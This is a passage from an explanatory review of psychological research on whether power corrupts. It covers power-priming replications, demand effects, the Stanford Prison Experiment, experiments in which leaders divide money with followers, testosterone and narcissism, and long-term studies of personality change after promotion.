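Brief reminders of power probably have no meaningful effect on perspective-taking. In the restaurant test, the best estimate is close to zero, and the upper limit of about 0.11 is below what psychologists usually call a small effect. The forehead task results are compatible with a larger effect but aren't good evidence of one. Years of real power might still make people worse at taking other viewpoints, perhaps because other people do most of the adjusting to them, so they get out of practice. These experiments can't test that, so they neither support nor refute the corruption account.

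Studies have not consistently found that power makes people better or worse at reading emotions. Accuracy seems more likely to depend on whether a powerful person has a reason to pay attention. That would still be bad for subordinates whose feelings don't affect their boss's goals, but changing those goals might be enough to fix the problem.

Powerful people probably care less about strangers' distress on average, but the estimate is imprecise and relies heavily on one study, in which 118 students rated their own sense of power. It is much less certain that power reduces compassion. The students who felt powerful responded less strongly, perhaps because they felt powerful, or perhaps because they had been less compassionate since childhood and this had helped them get their way. People who feel less compassion also don't necessarily treat others worse, since a manager can feel little for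 an employee and still give him the week off. Experiments with real money and real subordinates can test more directly whether people with power are less generous.

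## Can experiments that only remind people of power be trusted?

*The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments in which 54% of the manipulations relied on power priming, which reminds people of power instead of giving them any. Priming is cheap and quick, but when other researchers repeat the experiments with more people, the effects on behaviour tend to be close to zero. The laboratory evidence that power corrupts is therefore weaker than it once looked. But priming leaves out so much of real power that these weak results are poor evidence that power is harmless.

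### Three ways to prime power

The recall task, which the restaurant experiment also used, starts with a prompt such as "recall a particular incident in which you had power over another individual or individuals." The prompt explains that power means controlling whether someone gets what they want, or being in a position to evaluate them. Participants write for a few minutes about what happened and how they felt, while comparison groups write about lacking power or about an ordinary day. Everyone then does the task the researchers want to study, such as choosing between gambles.

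In the word task, participants rearrange jumbled words into sentences. One group gets neutral words and the other gets words connected with power, such as "obeyed the her staff", which might become "the staff obeyed her". The task is meant to bring power to mind without participants noticing, and Sturm and Antonakis think this may make it a better method than recall.

The third method uses posture. In 2010, Carney, Cuddy and Yap asked 42 people to hold either two expansive poses or two constricted ones, for a minute each. They reported that the poses affected people's hormones, their willingness to gamble and how powerful they felt.

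None of these methods gives participants anyone to have power over. Someone who recalls supervising a trainee can't help or hurt the trainee now, and she loses nothing if she behaves badly in the next task. The exercise also lasts only minutes, too short for staff to start flattering her or for her to form habits. Recall does at least bring to mind a real person, and perhaps the responsibility she felt for him. But researchers don't control what people remember, so one participant may write about dismissing an employee and another about babysitting. A jumbled sentence may have nothing to do with the participant, and people can sprawl in a chair without thinking about power.

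### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments?

In 2012, Burgmer and Englich reported that recalling power made people much better at putting golf balls (d = 0.71) and throwing darts (d = 0.73). Putting is a useful test of the recall task, even though it has nothing to do with corruption, because successful putts are easy to count.

Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment with 73 students. Those who had recalled having power holed an average of 4.25 putts out of 8, and the others holed 4.05. When another 70 students putted from twice the distance, the averages were 2.31 and 1.71, respectively. In two online experiments, participants traced a drawing while seeing their movements reversed as if in a mirror. Across all four experiments, with 603 people, the effect of recalling power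 was d = 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.22.

The two golf experiments averaged about 0.25, so the online ones must have averaged about 0.04. That difference could easily be due to chance, or tracing may be a different skill from golf. But a researcher was with the golfers throughout, and Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that an experimenter can influence participants unintentionally.

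The posture results have fared no better. Khademi and colleagues cite replications by Jonas and colleagues and by Ranehill and colleagues in which posing changed people's reported feelings of power but nothing else. Ranehill's team tested 200 people, using a computer to give the instructions so that the experimenter didn't know who was holding which pose. People in expansive poses said they felt more powerful (d = 0.34). They took slightly fewer risks with money than the others (d = −0.18) and their testosterone rose slightly less (d = −0.20), but neither difference was statistically significant. There was also no clear effect on cortisol, a stress hormone. The published figures imply an interval of about −0.45 to 0.10 for the effect on risk-taking, so if expansive poses do make people take more risks with money, the effect is small.

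Ranehill's participants held each pose for three minutes instead of one. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that longer poses might feel awkward and so make people feel less powerful. But Ranehill's participants did feel more powerful, and the results were much the same among those who found the poses comfortable.

Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell (2023), in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, tested an idea that bears more directly on corruption. If powerful people care less about their reputations, they have one less reason to behave well. The researchers expected people primed with power to worry less about what others thought of them, and people primed with powerlessness to worry more. They measured both felt power and concern for reputation on seven-point scales:

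| Study | Prime | People analysed | Felt power (power / neutral / powerless) | Concern for reputation (power / neutral / powerless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief recall | 283 | 4.50 / 4.52 / 4.64 | 5.27 / 5.16 / 5.37 |
| 2 | Completing words such as "CONT_OLL_NG" | 288 | 4.52 / 4.38 / 4.43 | 4.99 / 5.01 / 5.05 |
| 3 | Detailed recall | 258 | 4.77 / 4.37 / 4.21 | 5.10 / 5.00 / 4.99 |

In the first two studies, the primes didn't clearly change how powerful people felt. For the third, the researchers asked participants to describe the memory in more detail and made clear that the question about power meant how powerful they felt at that moment. This time, people who recalled having power felt more powerful than the neutral group, but they weren't less concerned about their reputations. The figures imply a slight increase in concern (d of about 0.08, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.38),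 so a reduction much larger than 0.2 is unlikely.

These results fit the failure of the restaurant experiment in Many Labs 3, but researchers still argue over some replications. In 2019, Mayiwar and Lai repeated a study of recalled power and stereotyping, and the original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new results largely supported theirs. They said the findings on stereotyping were weaker because the measure was unreliable, and that another outcome didn't differ from the control group because the instructions had changed. An unreliable measure can hide a real effect, but defenders of a finding can point to some difference in almost any replication. The explanation should therefore count for little until someone corrects the fault and finds the effect.

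Imada and colleagues called for a systematic review to estimate how much publication bias has inflated the apparent effects of power priming. The motor-skill studies show how much this bias could matter. When Cusack and colleagues added the two original experiments to their own results, the estimate rose from 0.09 to 0.19, with an interval that barely excluded zero (0.001 to 0.38), even though the original experiments supplied only 12% of the participants. If the original experiments were published because their results were striking, 0.09 is closer to the true effect.

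### Guessing what the researcher expects

People who have just written about having power and are then asked whether they would break a rule may answer as they think a powerful person would. The psychologist Olivier Corneille and a co-author distinguish demand characteristics, the cues that give participants such ideas, from demand effects, the changes those cues cause in a study's results. An experiment can contain many such cues without any of them changing how participants behave.

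Khademi and colleagues measured both in an online experiment with 1,632 people. Some participants recalled having or lacking power. Others either divided five lottery tickets among five strangers, keeping none for themselves, or watched someone else do so. The researchers asked half of each group how powerful they felt. Everyone then rated their own willingness to take risks and made two sets of risky choices for real money. At the end, participants chose from a list what they thought the study was about, with a small bonus for being right, and stated the hypothesis. The share who correctly said that power was supposed to increase risk-taking was:

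| Method | Not asked how powerful they felt | Asked how powerful they felt |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing or watching | 7% | 32% |
| Recalling | 33% | 46% |

The list may have given people the idea. When Khademi and colleagues first asked an open question, the figures ranged from 0.5% to 12%. The true level of awareness is probably somewhere in between.

People with real or recalled power rated themselves as slightly more willing to take risks (d of about 0.10), but they took no more risks when money was at stake. The intervals for both paid tasks rule out an increase larger than about 0.12. Demand effects would produce this pattern, because people can lose money by acting bold in a gamble but not by calling themselves bold on a questionnaire. But the self-ratings may also reflect a real change in how people see themselves.

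The experiment doesn't show whether guessing the hypothesis strengthened the effect. The researchers estimated that guessing it added 0.34 points to the effect of power on a seven-point self-rating, but the interval ran from about −0.8 to 1.5. They still advise against methods that give the hypothesis away, because some participants who guess it may play along and others may deliberately do the opposite.

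There is also evidence that participants mostly don't change their behavior to fit what researchers expect. A preprint called *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports on 2,254 people in tasks that included dividing money with someone else. Even explicit hints about what the researchers expected had no detectable effect. So demand effects could explain the early successes of power priming, but this hasn't been established, and chance and selective publication may be enough to explain them.

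In face-to-face experiments, the researcher's expectations can also affect the results. In *The role of experimenter belief in social priming* (2018), Gilder and Heerey separately varied which prime participants received and which prime the experimenter thought they had received. Across four experiments, the experimenter's belief changed how participants behaved and the prime didn't. The belief also changed how participants saw the experimenter, which suggests that the experimenters had behaved differently towards them. Perhaps they deferred more to people they thought they had primed with power. If so, the participants were responding to how someone treated them, which is closer to having real power than recalling a memory is.

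### Why not just ask people whether they feel powerful?

Researchers often include a manipulation check, a question or score meant to show that a prime worked. Sturm and Antonakis object that many such checks only confirm that participants followed the instructions. In the first golf replication, for example, people who didn't know the participants' groups rated how much power each written memory described. The groups averaged 5.43 and 1.25 on an eight-point scale, so participants had clearly written about what they were asked to, but the ratings don't show whether they felt powerful when they putted.

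Asking "How powerful do you feel?" is a more direct check, but participants who have guessed the purpose know which answer the researcher wants. They can say they feel powerful and then behave accordingly in the main task. The experiment will then pass the check and produce the predicted behaviour, even though the participants felt no different.

The timing of the check is also a problem. If researchers ask before the main task, they give the topic away, as they did to many of the people who divided lottery tickets. If they ask afterwards, participants may answer to fit what they have just done. Some researchers therefore run the check on a separate group. That removes the hint from the main experiment, but people in either group can still guess the purpose from the prime.

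How strong the prime appears may also depend on how directly researchers ask people whether they feel powerful. In a pre-test by Khademi and colleagues, people who had recalled having power scored 5.08 out of 7 when asked directly how powerful they felt, and people who had recalled lacking it scored 2.97. Imada and colleagues used less direct statements, about things like getting others to listen, and found a gap of only 0.56 points even after detailed recall. The participants and instructions also differed, so people giving the answers they think researchers want may not explain all of this, but a large gap on the direct question doesn't prove that people's feelings changed much.

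### Does recall work only when the memory comes easily?

Lammers and colleagues offer a different explanation for the failed replications. They propose that recalling power affects people only when the memory comes to mind easily. Someone who struggles to think of an example may conclude that she isn't a powerful person. Similarly, in a 1991 study, people who listed twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who listed six, apparently because twelve were hard to think of.

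In their first three experiments, Lammers and colleagues had people recall having or lacking power, measured an outcome, and then asked how easy the recall had been. The table shows how much higher the group that recalled having power scored:

| Participants | Outcome | Average ease | Easier recall (+1 SD) | Harder recall (−1 SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | Confidence (1 to 7) | 0.56 | 1.17 | −0.05 |
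| 146 | Delay before obeying a landlord's request to move out (1 to 10) | 0.30 | 1.65 | −1.05 |
| 100 | Acceptability of speeding when late (1 to 7) | 0.32 | 1.34 | −0.70 |

In all three, the effects were larger when recall was easier, but at average ease only the effect on confidence was statistically significant. The researchers also did not control how easy recall was. People who often have power may find it easy to remember, and people who have just described themselves as confident may be more likely to say that the task was easy.

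The published coefficients also show that the speeding result came almost entirely from people who had recalled *lacking* power. Among them, people who found the recall one standard deviation easier rated speeding 0.90 points less acceptable on average. Among people who had recalled having power, the same difference went with a rating only 0.12 points higher. The landlord experiment tended in the same direction, though less strongly. These two experiments are therefore better evidence that vivid memories of being under someone's control make people cautious than that easy memories of power make them unethical. Both also asked about imaginary situations and didn't observe actual behavior.

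The fourth experiment is the strongest because it randomly assigned people to an easier or harder recall task. Lammers and colleagues asked 202 people for either two or eight examples of having or lacking power. With two examples, those who recalled having power were more confident than those who recalled lacking it (5.26 against 4.09). With eight, the gap nearly disappeared (4.76 against 4.62).

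However, difficulty may not be the reason. People who had to list eight examples wrote about 39 characters for each, compared with 58 for those who listed two, so they may have thought less about each memory. The groups were also uneven, with 116 people in one and 86 in the other. If each person had an equal chance of either task, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so some people may have quit when they saw eight boxes to fill.

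Lammers and colleagues also use this experiment to answer the criticism about demand effects. They argue that writing eight examples should make the purpose more obvious than writing two, yet it produced the weaker effect. This counts against the idea that participants were playing along. But people who are frustrated with a task may be less willing to play along, even if they know what the researcher wants.

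Lammers and colleagues set their sample sizes in advance and say they report every measure, but the paper doesn't mention registering the prediction publicly before collecting data. Without a registered prediction, researchers can easily present a failure to find an effect as a discovery about when the effect occurs. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), psychologists did this with the claim that words about old age make people walk more slowly, publishing several failed replications as successful demonstrations of the effect's limits. Two of the four ease-of-recall experiments also found no significant overall effect of recalling power.

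All four studies found the predicted role for ease. Lammers and colleagues estimate that each had about a 75% chance of detecting it, so the chance that all four would was about 31% (0.749⁴). A 31% chance is no reason to suspect that they left out failed studies.

No independent study has confirmed this explanation so far. Imada and colleagues used the same four-item measure of ease in their third study, and the prime didn't have a stronger effect on how powerful people felt when they found recall easier. Ease did alter the effect of the primes on concern for reputation, but neither primed group differed clearly from the neutral group at any level of ease they checked. They suggest that ease may matter only for certain outcomes, such as confidence. The explanation also fits the Many Labs 3 results only if recall was unusually hard at nearly every site, and there is no particular reason to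 think it was.

### What can a failed prime show about real power?

Whether these experiments can be trusted depends first on whether the prime made people feel powerful. If it didn't, as in Imada and colleagues' first two studies, the experiment tested the prime rather than power. If people did feel more powerful but behaved no differently, as in the posture studies, the result counts against theories in which a brief feeling of power is enough to change behaviour. Approach-inhibition theory is open to this objection because it gives feelings a large role in how power affects people.

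Power could also corrupt people through mechanisms that don't depend on feelings. When Ruth ran the hospital's purchasing team, her buyers stopped telling her about problems because she set their bonuses. If she spends three minutes remembering that job, nobody around her has a new reason to keep quiet, so if the reminder doesn't change her behavior, that isn't evidence about whether silence corrupts managers.

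Even where feelings do matter, a prime may reproduce only a small part of the effect. Let d_real be the effect of holding a powerful job and f the fraction of it that a prime reproduces:

$$d_{\text{prime}} = f \times d_{\text{real}}$$

If holding a real position of power worsens conduct by half a standard deviation, and being reminded of power has a tenth of that effect, the effect in the laboratory is 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group, far more than in any of these experiments. Nobody knows what fraction of the real effect a reminder produces, and it could be different for cheating and for confidence. If the fraction is close to zero, experiments that find an effect of reminders are no more informative about real power than experiments that don't.

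This weakens one piece of evidence for the selection account, Kim and Guinote's finding that writing about power made no clear difference to cheating on puzzles. Their art-gallery experiment is more informative because its managers actually controlled someone else's reward.

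## What happens when people are randomly given real power over others?

When experimenters give people real control over others' pay, many take extra for themselves, and more do so as their control grows. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, honest people took less than others at first, but having more power increased their selfish choices about as much as it increased other people's. The evidence that power makes people more narcissistic is much weaker. Power also has no consistent effect on how much people help or give to others.

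### Managers with and without control over pay

In David Kipnis's classic 1972 experiment, 28 business students supervised workers from a distance (MacLellan, 2013, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*). Half could raise a worker's pay, cut it or transfer the worker to another job. The other half could only use persuasion.

Managers with control over pay relied on persuasion in just 32 of their 198 attempts to influence workers (16%). Managers without that control used it every time because they had no alternative, so the difference shows only that managers used other methods when they had them. The managers' opinions of the workers are more informative. Those with control over pay rated their workers lower and were much less likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. Only 35% of them wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79%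 of the others. Power didn't affect the managers' self-esteem.

The experiment was small. If each group had 14 managers, the coffee percentages represent 5 managers in one group and 11 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The results also have possible innocent explanations. A manager who pays bonuses has some reason to think that her staff work for the bonus, and she may find it awkward to socialise with someone whose pay she controls. Kipnis also found that managers who made more attempts to influence a worker thought less of that worker, but he didn't control the number of attempts, so some managers may have intervened more because they already had a low opinion of the worker.

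MacLellan couldn't find a published replication of Kipnis's study, and none of the nine specialists he contacted knew of one. His own pilot study didn't reproduce the main result. Managers who controlled pay used that power in only one of 16 attempts to influence workers. The pilot recorded only 28 attempts across both groups, too few to overturn Kipnis's finding, but the finding still has no independent support.

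### The Stanford Prison Experiment

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners. The guards made prisoners do push-ups, kept them from using the toilet and forced them to sleep on concrete. Zimbardo had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days. There are three main objections to the claim, often made, that the experiment proves power makes ordinary people cruel.

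The experimenters in the Stanford prison experiment coached the guards. Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher who studied the archive, reported in 2019 that the experimenters had told the guards what kind of atmosphere they wanted. In one recording, the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. At least some of the cruelty may therefore have been obedience to the experimenters rather than an effect of having power over the prisoners.

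Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam got very different results from a later mock prison, which they ran with the BBC and published in 2006. They too assigned men to the roles at random, but they didn't tell the guards how to behave. The guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. This shows that giving someone a guard's role doesn't reliably make him a tyrant. However, the guards knew they were on television, which may have restrained them.

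Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland raised a third objection in 2007, about who volunteers. They placed advertisements for a psychological study, some of which mentioned "prison life", as Zimbardo's had. People who answered the prison advertisements scored higher on aggressiveness, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy, than people who answered the others. Random assignment would still have made Zimbardo's guards similar to his prisoners, so who volunteered can't explain why one group mistreated the other. But both groups may have been harsher than average, and the same roles might have produced less cruelty among people with no interest in prisons. The advertisement could have attracted harsher people, and power over prisoners could then have let the guards act on that harshness.

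### Leaders who could take their followers' money

Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* says power "doesn't corrupt everyone equally". If so, researchers need to know what people are like before they get power. Bendahan and colleagues measured this in the second of their two experiments with business students in Switzerland.

The first experiment was simpler. The researchers randomly made 162 students leaders, and each leader decided once how to divide money with either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. Some leaders had three options and others had a fourth, much more selfish one. The payoffs in points were:

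| Leader's choice | Leader | One follower | Each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial | 370 | 10 | 130 |

A hundred points were worth $5.60. For every 5 points a leader gained by choosing an antisocial option over the default, the followers together lost 6. The researchers never used the word "antisocial" with the students. They described similar situations to 90 other students, who judged that leaders with more followers and options had more power, but the researchers didn't ask the actual leaders how powerful they felt.

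After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers estimated that this share of leaders would choose an antisocial or very antisocial option:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a model of how satisfied a leader is with a choice:

$$U = L + lx - \lambda(p)\max(x-n,\,0)$$

A leader starts with pay L and can shift an amount x towards himself, gaining l for each unit of x. The norm, n, is the largest x that other people consider acceptable. For each unit beyond n, he feels discomfort λ, which the researchers expect to shrink as his power p grows. He breaks the norm if l is greater than λ(p).

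The experiment shows that leaders with more power took more, but it doesn't show that their discomfort shrank because they had power. Taking 50 points costs a single follower 60, but it costs each of three followers only 20. Suppose a leader dislikes getting further ahead of each follower, and w is the number of points he would give up to avoid each extra point of inequality. The antisocial option widens the gap by 110 points with one follower (from 30 to 140) and by 70 points with three (from 30 to 100). He takes the money if:

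$$50 > w \times \text{increase in the gap}$$

A leader takes followers' money if w, which measures how much he cares about fairness, is below about 0.45 with one follower or about 0.71 with three. A leader whose w is 0.6 would therefore take money from three followers but not from one, even though he cares about fairness equally in both cases.

The fourth option has a similar problem, because it offers a gain of 150 points ($8.40) instead of 50 ($2.80). Someone who wouldn't act against his conscience for the smaller amount may still do so for the larger one.

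Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that the harm to each follower shrinks as a leader has more followers. They designed it that way so that leaders with more followers wouldn't also earn more from the same choice. They also point out that real power often works like this, as when an official steals a large sum that costs each taxpayer very little. An institution should worry about that official whether or not the job changed his character.

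### Were honest leaders protected?

For their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues gave students a personality questionnaire several weeks in advance. It included a measure of honesty, and low scores on this measure tend to go with all three dark traits. On the day of the experiment, the students played a game that measured selfishness and then said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed the antisocial option. The researchers told everyone this result before the leaders made any decisions.

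The 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. They all began with one follower and three options. The researchers then randomly gave 72 of them more power, adding two followers in the second stage and a very antisocial option in the third. That option raised a leader's pay from 100 points to 250 and cut each follower's from 70 to 10. The other 96 leaders kept their original follower and options. Leaders earned $59 on average, a considerable sum for students.

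The published correlations imply roughly these averages for the number of antisocial or very antisocial choices out of five:

| Stage | What changed for the high-power group | Low-power group | High-power group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Two more followers | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | A very antisocial option | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Extra power therefore led to about one more selfish choice in every five. Most of the increase came in the third stage, when the leaders could take much more money. The increase in the second stage was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

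Bendahan and colleagues also counted how many leaders kept to their own stated standards. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option, 47% of the low-power group never chose it or the very antisocial option in the last two stages, compared with 19% of the high-power group. This gap somewhat overstates the effect of power, because the high-power group happened to be more selfish in the first stage, before it had any extra power. The increase from each group's starting point is a fairer measure.

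Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices than other leaders at both the start and the end, but their honesty didn't clearly reduce the increase that came with power. The estimate suggests a slightly larger increase among honest leaders, but it is uncertain. For a leader one standard deviation more honest than average, the 95% interval runs from an effect of power about 30% smaller to one about 50% larger. Honesty is therefore worth looking for in a leader, because honest people start out less selfish, but it doesn't replace limits on what the leader can take.

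This result fits poorly with the amplification account. The researchers found no clear evidence that power widened the gap between honest and dishonest leaders, or that it had a larger effect on people who had been selfish in the earlier game. The increase looks more like a general response to temptation than the effect of greed people already had, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference.

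Bendahan and colleagues conclude that even honest leaders "rather easily changed their moral perspectives". The experiment doesn't show that, because the researchers never asked the leaders again what a responsible leader should do. Many may have broken a rule they still believed in.

### Did leaders get worse with time?

The researchers had leaders make repeated decisions partly because they suspected that people become more corrupt the longer they have power. The low-power leaders hardly changed over 15 decisions, so practice at dividing money wasn't enough to make them more selfish. The high-power leaders did become more corrupt, but their power grew at the same time.

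To separate the effect of having more power from the effect of holding it longer, researchers would have to increase leaders' power once, keep it at that level and see whether the leaders kept becoming more selfish. Bendahan and colleagues added up the choices within each stage, so their results don't show whether leaders became more selfish between the first and fifth decisions at the same level of power. The whole game also took place on one day, so it couldn't show longer-term changes.

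### Does power raise a dark trait?

Bendahan and colleagues measured conduct, but the most direct test of whether power raises a dark trait seems to be an experiment by Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism Among Individuals With High Baseline Testosterone*. They recruited 206 people, had usable data from 192, and measured testosterone in saliva before giving anyone power.

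The participants arrived in groups and expected to do a task together. The researchers told each participant that they had earned the top score on leadership tests. They then told each person in a randomly chosen half that they would be the boss, who would instruct and evaluate the others and decide how to split the group's earnings. The rest expected to share control and money equally. While they waited, everyone filled in a standard narcissism questionnaire and another about misusing power. The group task never took place, so the bosses never actually controlled other people's money.

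Among people with high testosterone, the bosses scored higher than the others on exploitative entitlement, the part of narcissism that involves demanding special treatment and using people. The figures imply a d of about 0.47 (95% interval about 0.06 to 0.87). Among people with low testosterone, the effect was close to zero (−0.03), but its interval ran from about −0.43 to 0.37. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = .091), so the experiment doesn't establish that power makes only high-testosterone people more entitled.

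The study also doesn't establish an effect on people in general. Across all participants, being made boss raised entitlement slightly (d of about 0.22), but the effect was not statistically significant, and feelings of superiority and self-admiration didn't clearly change. Yet the University of Melbourne's press release, *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, quotes Mead as saying that the work is the first to show that power "causes people to become more narcissistic".

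The evidence on misusing power is somewhat stronger. High-testosterone bosses were more willing to agree, for example, that it is fine to take credit for a subordinate's idea now and then (d of about 0.53). Low-testosterone bosses were not, and this time the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = .039). But agreeing with a statement has no consequences for the boss or anyone else. In Kim and Guinote's art-gallery experiment, the managers had real power and excused dishonesty slightly less than their assistants did.

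Mead and colleagues also report that increased entitlement statistically explained why the high-testosterone bosses were more willing to misuse power. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't assign entitlement, and participants answered both questionnaires in the same sitting, so something else about being boss could have raised both scores.

### Why a higher score isn't a changed personality

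A questionnaire score reflects three things:

$$\text{score} = \text{lasting trait} + \text{momentary state} + \text{error}$$

Because the researchers chose the bosses at random, a higher score among them a few minutes later probably reflects a change in their momentary state. Mead and colleagues reworded the instructions to ask how people felt at that moment. One item is about insisting on the respect one is due, and someone who has just become the boss may reasonably think she is due more for the next hour.

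To find out whether a trait had changed, the researchers would have had to retest the participants weeks later, when they no longer expected to be anyone's boss. If the bosses remained more entitled with their friends and families, that would suggest a lasting change.

### What does testosterone stand for?

In the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, power also had a larger effect on leaders with higher testosterone. Extra power increased selfish choices more than twice as much in leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average as in those one standard deviation below. Power still had a clear effect on the low-testosterone group, unlike in the entitlement results.

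Neither team gave participants testosterone, so these results don't show that the hormone was responsible. People with more testosterone tend to be more dominant, and dominant people cheated more in Kim and Guinote's studies. Testosterone levels also vary with age, health and sleep, any of which might affect how people respond to power. To test the hormone's effect, researchers would have to give it to some participants and a placebo to others. Bendahan and colleagues note that this is difficult with men and raises ethical concerns.

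The two experiments define high testosterone differently, so they compare different groups of people. Because men have several times as much testosterone as women, Mead and colleagues scored each person against others of the same sex, so a woman whose level was high for a woman counted as high. Bendahan and colleagues used the actual amount and adjusted for sex separately. They argue that the first method measures a person's position among their own sex rather than the effect of testosterone. But sex and testosterone were so closely related in their own sample (a correlation of .69) that the effects of the two are hard to separate. In both experiments, some people responded to power more than others did, but testosterone may be only a rough marker of who those people are.

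### Do powerful people help less?

Someone can take more from others when given the chance and still be generous in other ways. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants in total. Overall, power made no clear difference in these experiments to behavior such as helping, donating and cooperating.

Most of the experiments asked people to remember or imagine having power. In the 29 results where experimenters gave people a role or control over resources, people with power were slightly less prosocial, but the difference could easily be due to chance (g = −0.10, interval −0.35 to 0.15; g is nearly the same as d).

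Power may make people much more generous in some situations and much less generous in others, even though the average effect is near zero. The true effects seem to vary between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Zhu and colleagues found that the effect partly depended on visibility. When other people could see what participants did, those with power were considerably more prosocial than those without it (g = 0.75). When nobody could see, they were less prosocial (g = −0.37), though the interval for that estimate just included zero. The leaders in both of Bendahan and colleagues' experiments were anonymous, which may help explain why so many of them took the money.

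The published data have serious problems, however. About twenty of the 106 effects have a sign that contradicts their confidence interval. For example, one is listed as −0.88 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14. An estimate has to lie inside its interval, so either the minus sign or the interval is wrong. If all of these minus signs were wrong, the simple average of the 106 effects would rise by about 0.2, which is more than enough to turn a slightly negative average positive. Five of the 13 effects for unseen behaviour have this problem, so the −0.37 is particularly doubtful.

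None of the ten effects for visible behaviour has a contradictory sign, but they have other weaknesses. Four come from two works by authors named Yang that have identical sample sizes and proportions of women, so they may be two experiments counted twice. The other six average about 0.6 and come from only two papers. In half of the ten, the appeal for help also emphasised what the giver would gain, so people with power may have been responding to the reward as well as the audience.

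Only two of the ten effects come from experiments that gave people a role or control over resources. Both are among the suspected duplicates, listed as 0.94 and 1.89. The evidence that an audience makes people with this kind of power more generous may therefore come from a single experiment with 90 participants.

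## Does promotion or a rise in rank change personality over the years?

People's personalities change slightly around the time they become managers, but studies that followed them for years have not found that they become less kind. New leaders in the United States and Australia grew a little more conscientious, meaning organised, hard-working and dependable. In Germany they grew less conscientious once they had the job, and some of their other traits had begun to change years before they got it. None of these studies used a questionnaire on narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, so they offer only indirect evidence about dark traits.

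The studies of promotion use long-running national surveys of work, income and health that also measure personality every few years. People answering a survey at home aren't trying to impress an employer, so they have less reason than job candidates to hide their faults.

### Changes that begin before the job

*Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2023) used the German Socio-Economic Panel to compare 2,683 people who became leaders with 33,663 who did not. Years before they became leaders, the first group were more extraverted, open to experience, emotionally stable, conscientious and willing to take risks than the others. They also felt more in control of their lives and trusted other people more.

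The job can't have caused these differences, and they don't look like signs of a dark personality. Trust is close to the opposite of Machiavellian cynicism, although the promoted employees at the wholesale company had, if anything, described themselves as less trusting.

The study covered the five years before and the five years after promotion, according to *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, an interview with Asselmann in the magazine of Adlershof, a Berlin science park. As the promotion approached, the future leaders (especially the men) became more extraverted, more open, more willing to take risks and more convinced that they controlled their own lives. Afterwards they became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, while their self-esteem rose. According to Adlershof's German press release, *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren*, the traits that had risen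 before promotion returned to their original levels.

Preparing for a job might change people. Someone who wants to run a department may start speaking up in meetings and volunteering for risky projects, then stop once she has the post. But personality could also affect who gets promoted. Asselmann points out in the interview that outgoing, risk-prone people are good at selling themselves and are more likely to be hired for an executive position and to accept it. Suppose a person's extraversion score drifts between 48 and 52 over the years, and employers tend to promote people when they are near 52. Average extraversion among those promoted would then rise before promotion and fall afterwards, even if neither the job nor the prospect of it had any effect.

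Either way, a researcher who first tested people just before promotion would conclude that power makes them more cautious, while one who first tested them five years earlier might find almost no change.

Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin (2022) presented the study as evidence that leaders aren't born but grow into the role long before they take it up. The gradual changes fit the idea that people grow into leadership, but they don't establish that leaders aren't born. The future leaders already differed from other people when the observation period began, and the study can't show whether those differences were inborn.

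A new manager who finds she can do a difficult job has good reason to think better of herself, so the lasting rise in self-esteem needn't be a sign of growing narcissism.

### Twenty years in America and eight in Australia

*Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) followed employees who became supervisors. In an American survey, 90 people supervised nobody in the mid-1990s but were supervisors both ten and twenty years later. In an Australian survey, 431 people supervised nobody in 2005 but were supervisors in 2009 and 2013.

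The researchers compared the new leaders with people who remained employees throughout, 161 in the United States and 818 in Australia. They chose these employees by propensity score matching. They estimated each person's chance of becoming a leader from age, gender, education, income and the Big Five personality traits at the start, then matched each new leader with up to two employees whose estimated chance was nearly the same. The two groups therefore began with similar average scores.

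On a four-point scale, the American leaders' conscientiousness rose by 0.08 points from one survey to the next, while the employees' hardly moved (−0.01). On a seven-point scale, the Australian leaders' rose by 0.16 points and the employees' by 0.08. If b is the extra change among leaders from one survey to the next, k the number of intervals between surveys and SD the standard deviation of the scores, the effect size is:

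$$d = \frac{b \times k}{SD}$$

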